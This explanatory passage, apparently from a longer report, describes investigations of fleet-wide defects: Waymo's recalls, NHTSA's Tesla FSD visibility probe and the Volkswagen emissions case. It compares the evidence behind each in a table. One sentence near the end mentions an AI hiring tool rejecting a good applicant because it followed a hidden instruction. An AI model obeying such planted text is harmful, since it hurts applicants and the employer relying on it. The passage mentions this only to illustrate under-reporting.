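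Waymo first dealt with standing water by keeping its cars out of places and weather with a high risk of flooding while it worked on a permanent remedy. CBS News reports that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets, which suggests that the restrictions hadn't been enough.

Waymo could identify every affected car because it owned them all and knew which software each one ran. This made it easy to deliver an update to the whole fleet, but a record that every car has the update doesn't show that the update works.

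### Tesla's cameras in poor visibility

Tesla's position differs because it has sold its cars to the public, and their hardware and software vary. Its Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a camera-based driver-assistance system that requires the driver to watch the road and be ready to take over. When glare, fog or dust impairs the cameras, FSD should detect the problem and warn the driver.

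NHTSA began investigating Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) in October 2024 after four reported crashes. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2026), which closed the first stage of the investigation on 18 March 2026, lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD didn't detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or didn't warn the driver until immediately before impact.

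The agency then moved to an engineering analysis, a more serious stage that can lead to a recall. Its estimate of the number of vehicles under investigation rose from 2,410,002 to 3,203,754. Nobody has shown that all of these vehicles have the defect.

The Associated Press (2026) reported Tesla's position that newer software would have prevented three of the nine crashes. NHTSA said only that the update "may have affected" three of them if the cars had had it. NHTSA's wording is safer to rely on because the agency received Tesla's analysis. Even if the stronger claim is right, the update would not have prevented the other six crashes.

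The claim is also a prediction by the company under investigation about crashes that had already happened. Someone could check it by replaying the recorded camera data through the old and new software and comparing when each gives a warning. In March, NHTSA didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

The count of nine may be too low. Tesla said that limits in its internal data and labelling had prevented it from uniformly identifying all relevant crashes, and the agency thought this could have led to under-reporting. Calculating a failure rate would also require knowing how far people drove with FSD in poor visibility.

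On 2 July 2026 NHTSA asked Tesla for some of the missing information. *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) covers every Tesla made for sale or lease that has ever had FSD active in the United States. The agency asked for each car's hardware version, the software version in each crash, and monthly mileage with FSD in use. It also asked which versions have a newer way of processing camera data that Tesla has said deals with glare.

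The agency began with a broad group and is collecting details it could use to divide that group, which is sensible when it is unclear which vehicles share a defect. If the crashes involve only some versions, a recall could cover far fewer than 3.2 million vehicles. If they involve every version, the reliance on cameras becomes a more likely cause, and a software update might not fix the problem.

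The analysis was still under way in October 2026, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026).

### Tests, reports and inferences

The five cases rest on different mixtures of evidence.

| Case | Tests | Reports from use | Inference about the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen | Three cars on the road, with the two Volkswagens also passing in a laboratory | Earlier reports of high emissions from European diesels | About 590,000 cars had cheating software, which the company's admissions supported |
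| Waymo, school buses | Waymo's own validation of the update | Media and school reports, citations and Waymo's monitoring | All 3,067 cars with the affected releases had the fault |
| Waymo, standing water | None in the recall report | One car on a flooded road | All 3,791 cars would respond to deep water in a similar way |
| Waymo, construction zones | None in the recall report | Six events in Phoenix and seven cars in the Bay Area | All 3,871 cars had the fault |
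| Tesla | Tesla's analysis of its update after the crashes | Nine crashes, possibly an undercount | The fault may extend across 3.2 million cars, which NHTSA is still investigating |

The Volkswagen case is the only one in which independent researchers tested cars before regulators acted. In the others, the first evidence came from public roads, where a failure could hurt someone. Reports from use reflect real conditions, but they favour failures that somebody notices. A Waymo car that passes a school bus in front of a camera is more likely to be reported than a hiring tool that rejects a good applicant because it followed a hidden instruction.

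Investigators had the strongest basis for generalizing to the fleet when they knew both the mechanism behind a defect and which vehicles had that mechanism. The Volkswagen case and the school-bus recall come closest to this. In the Tesla case, the regulator has a plausible common cause, the camera system, but is still asking which versions were involved. Investigators of the 40 AI systems would be in a similar position if they found several failures but didn't know which version of the base model each product ran.
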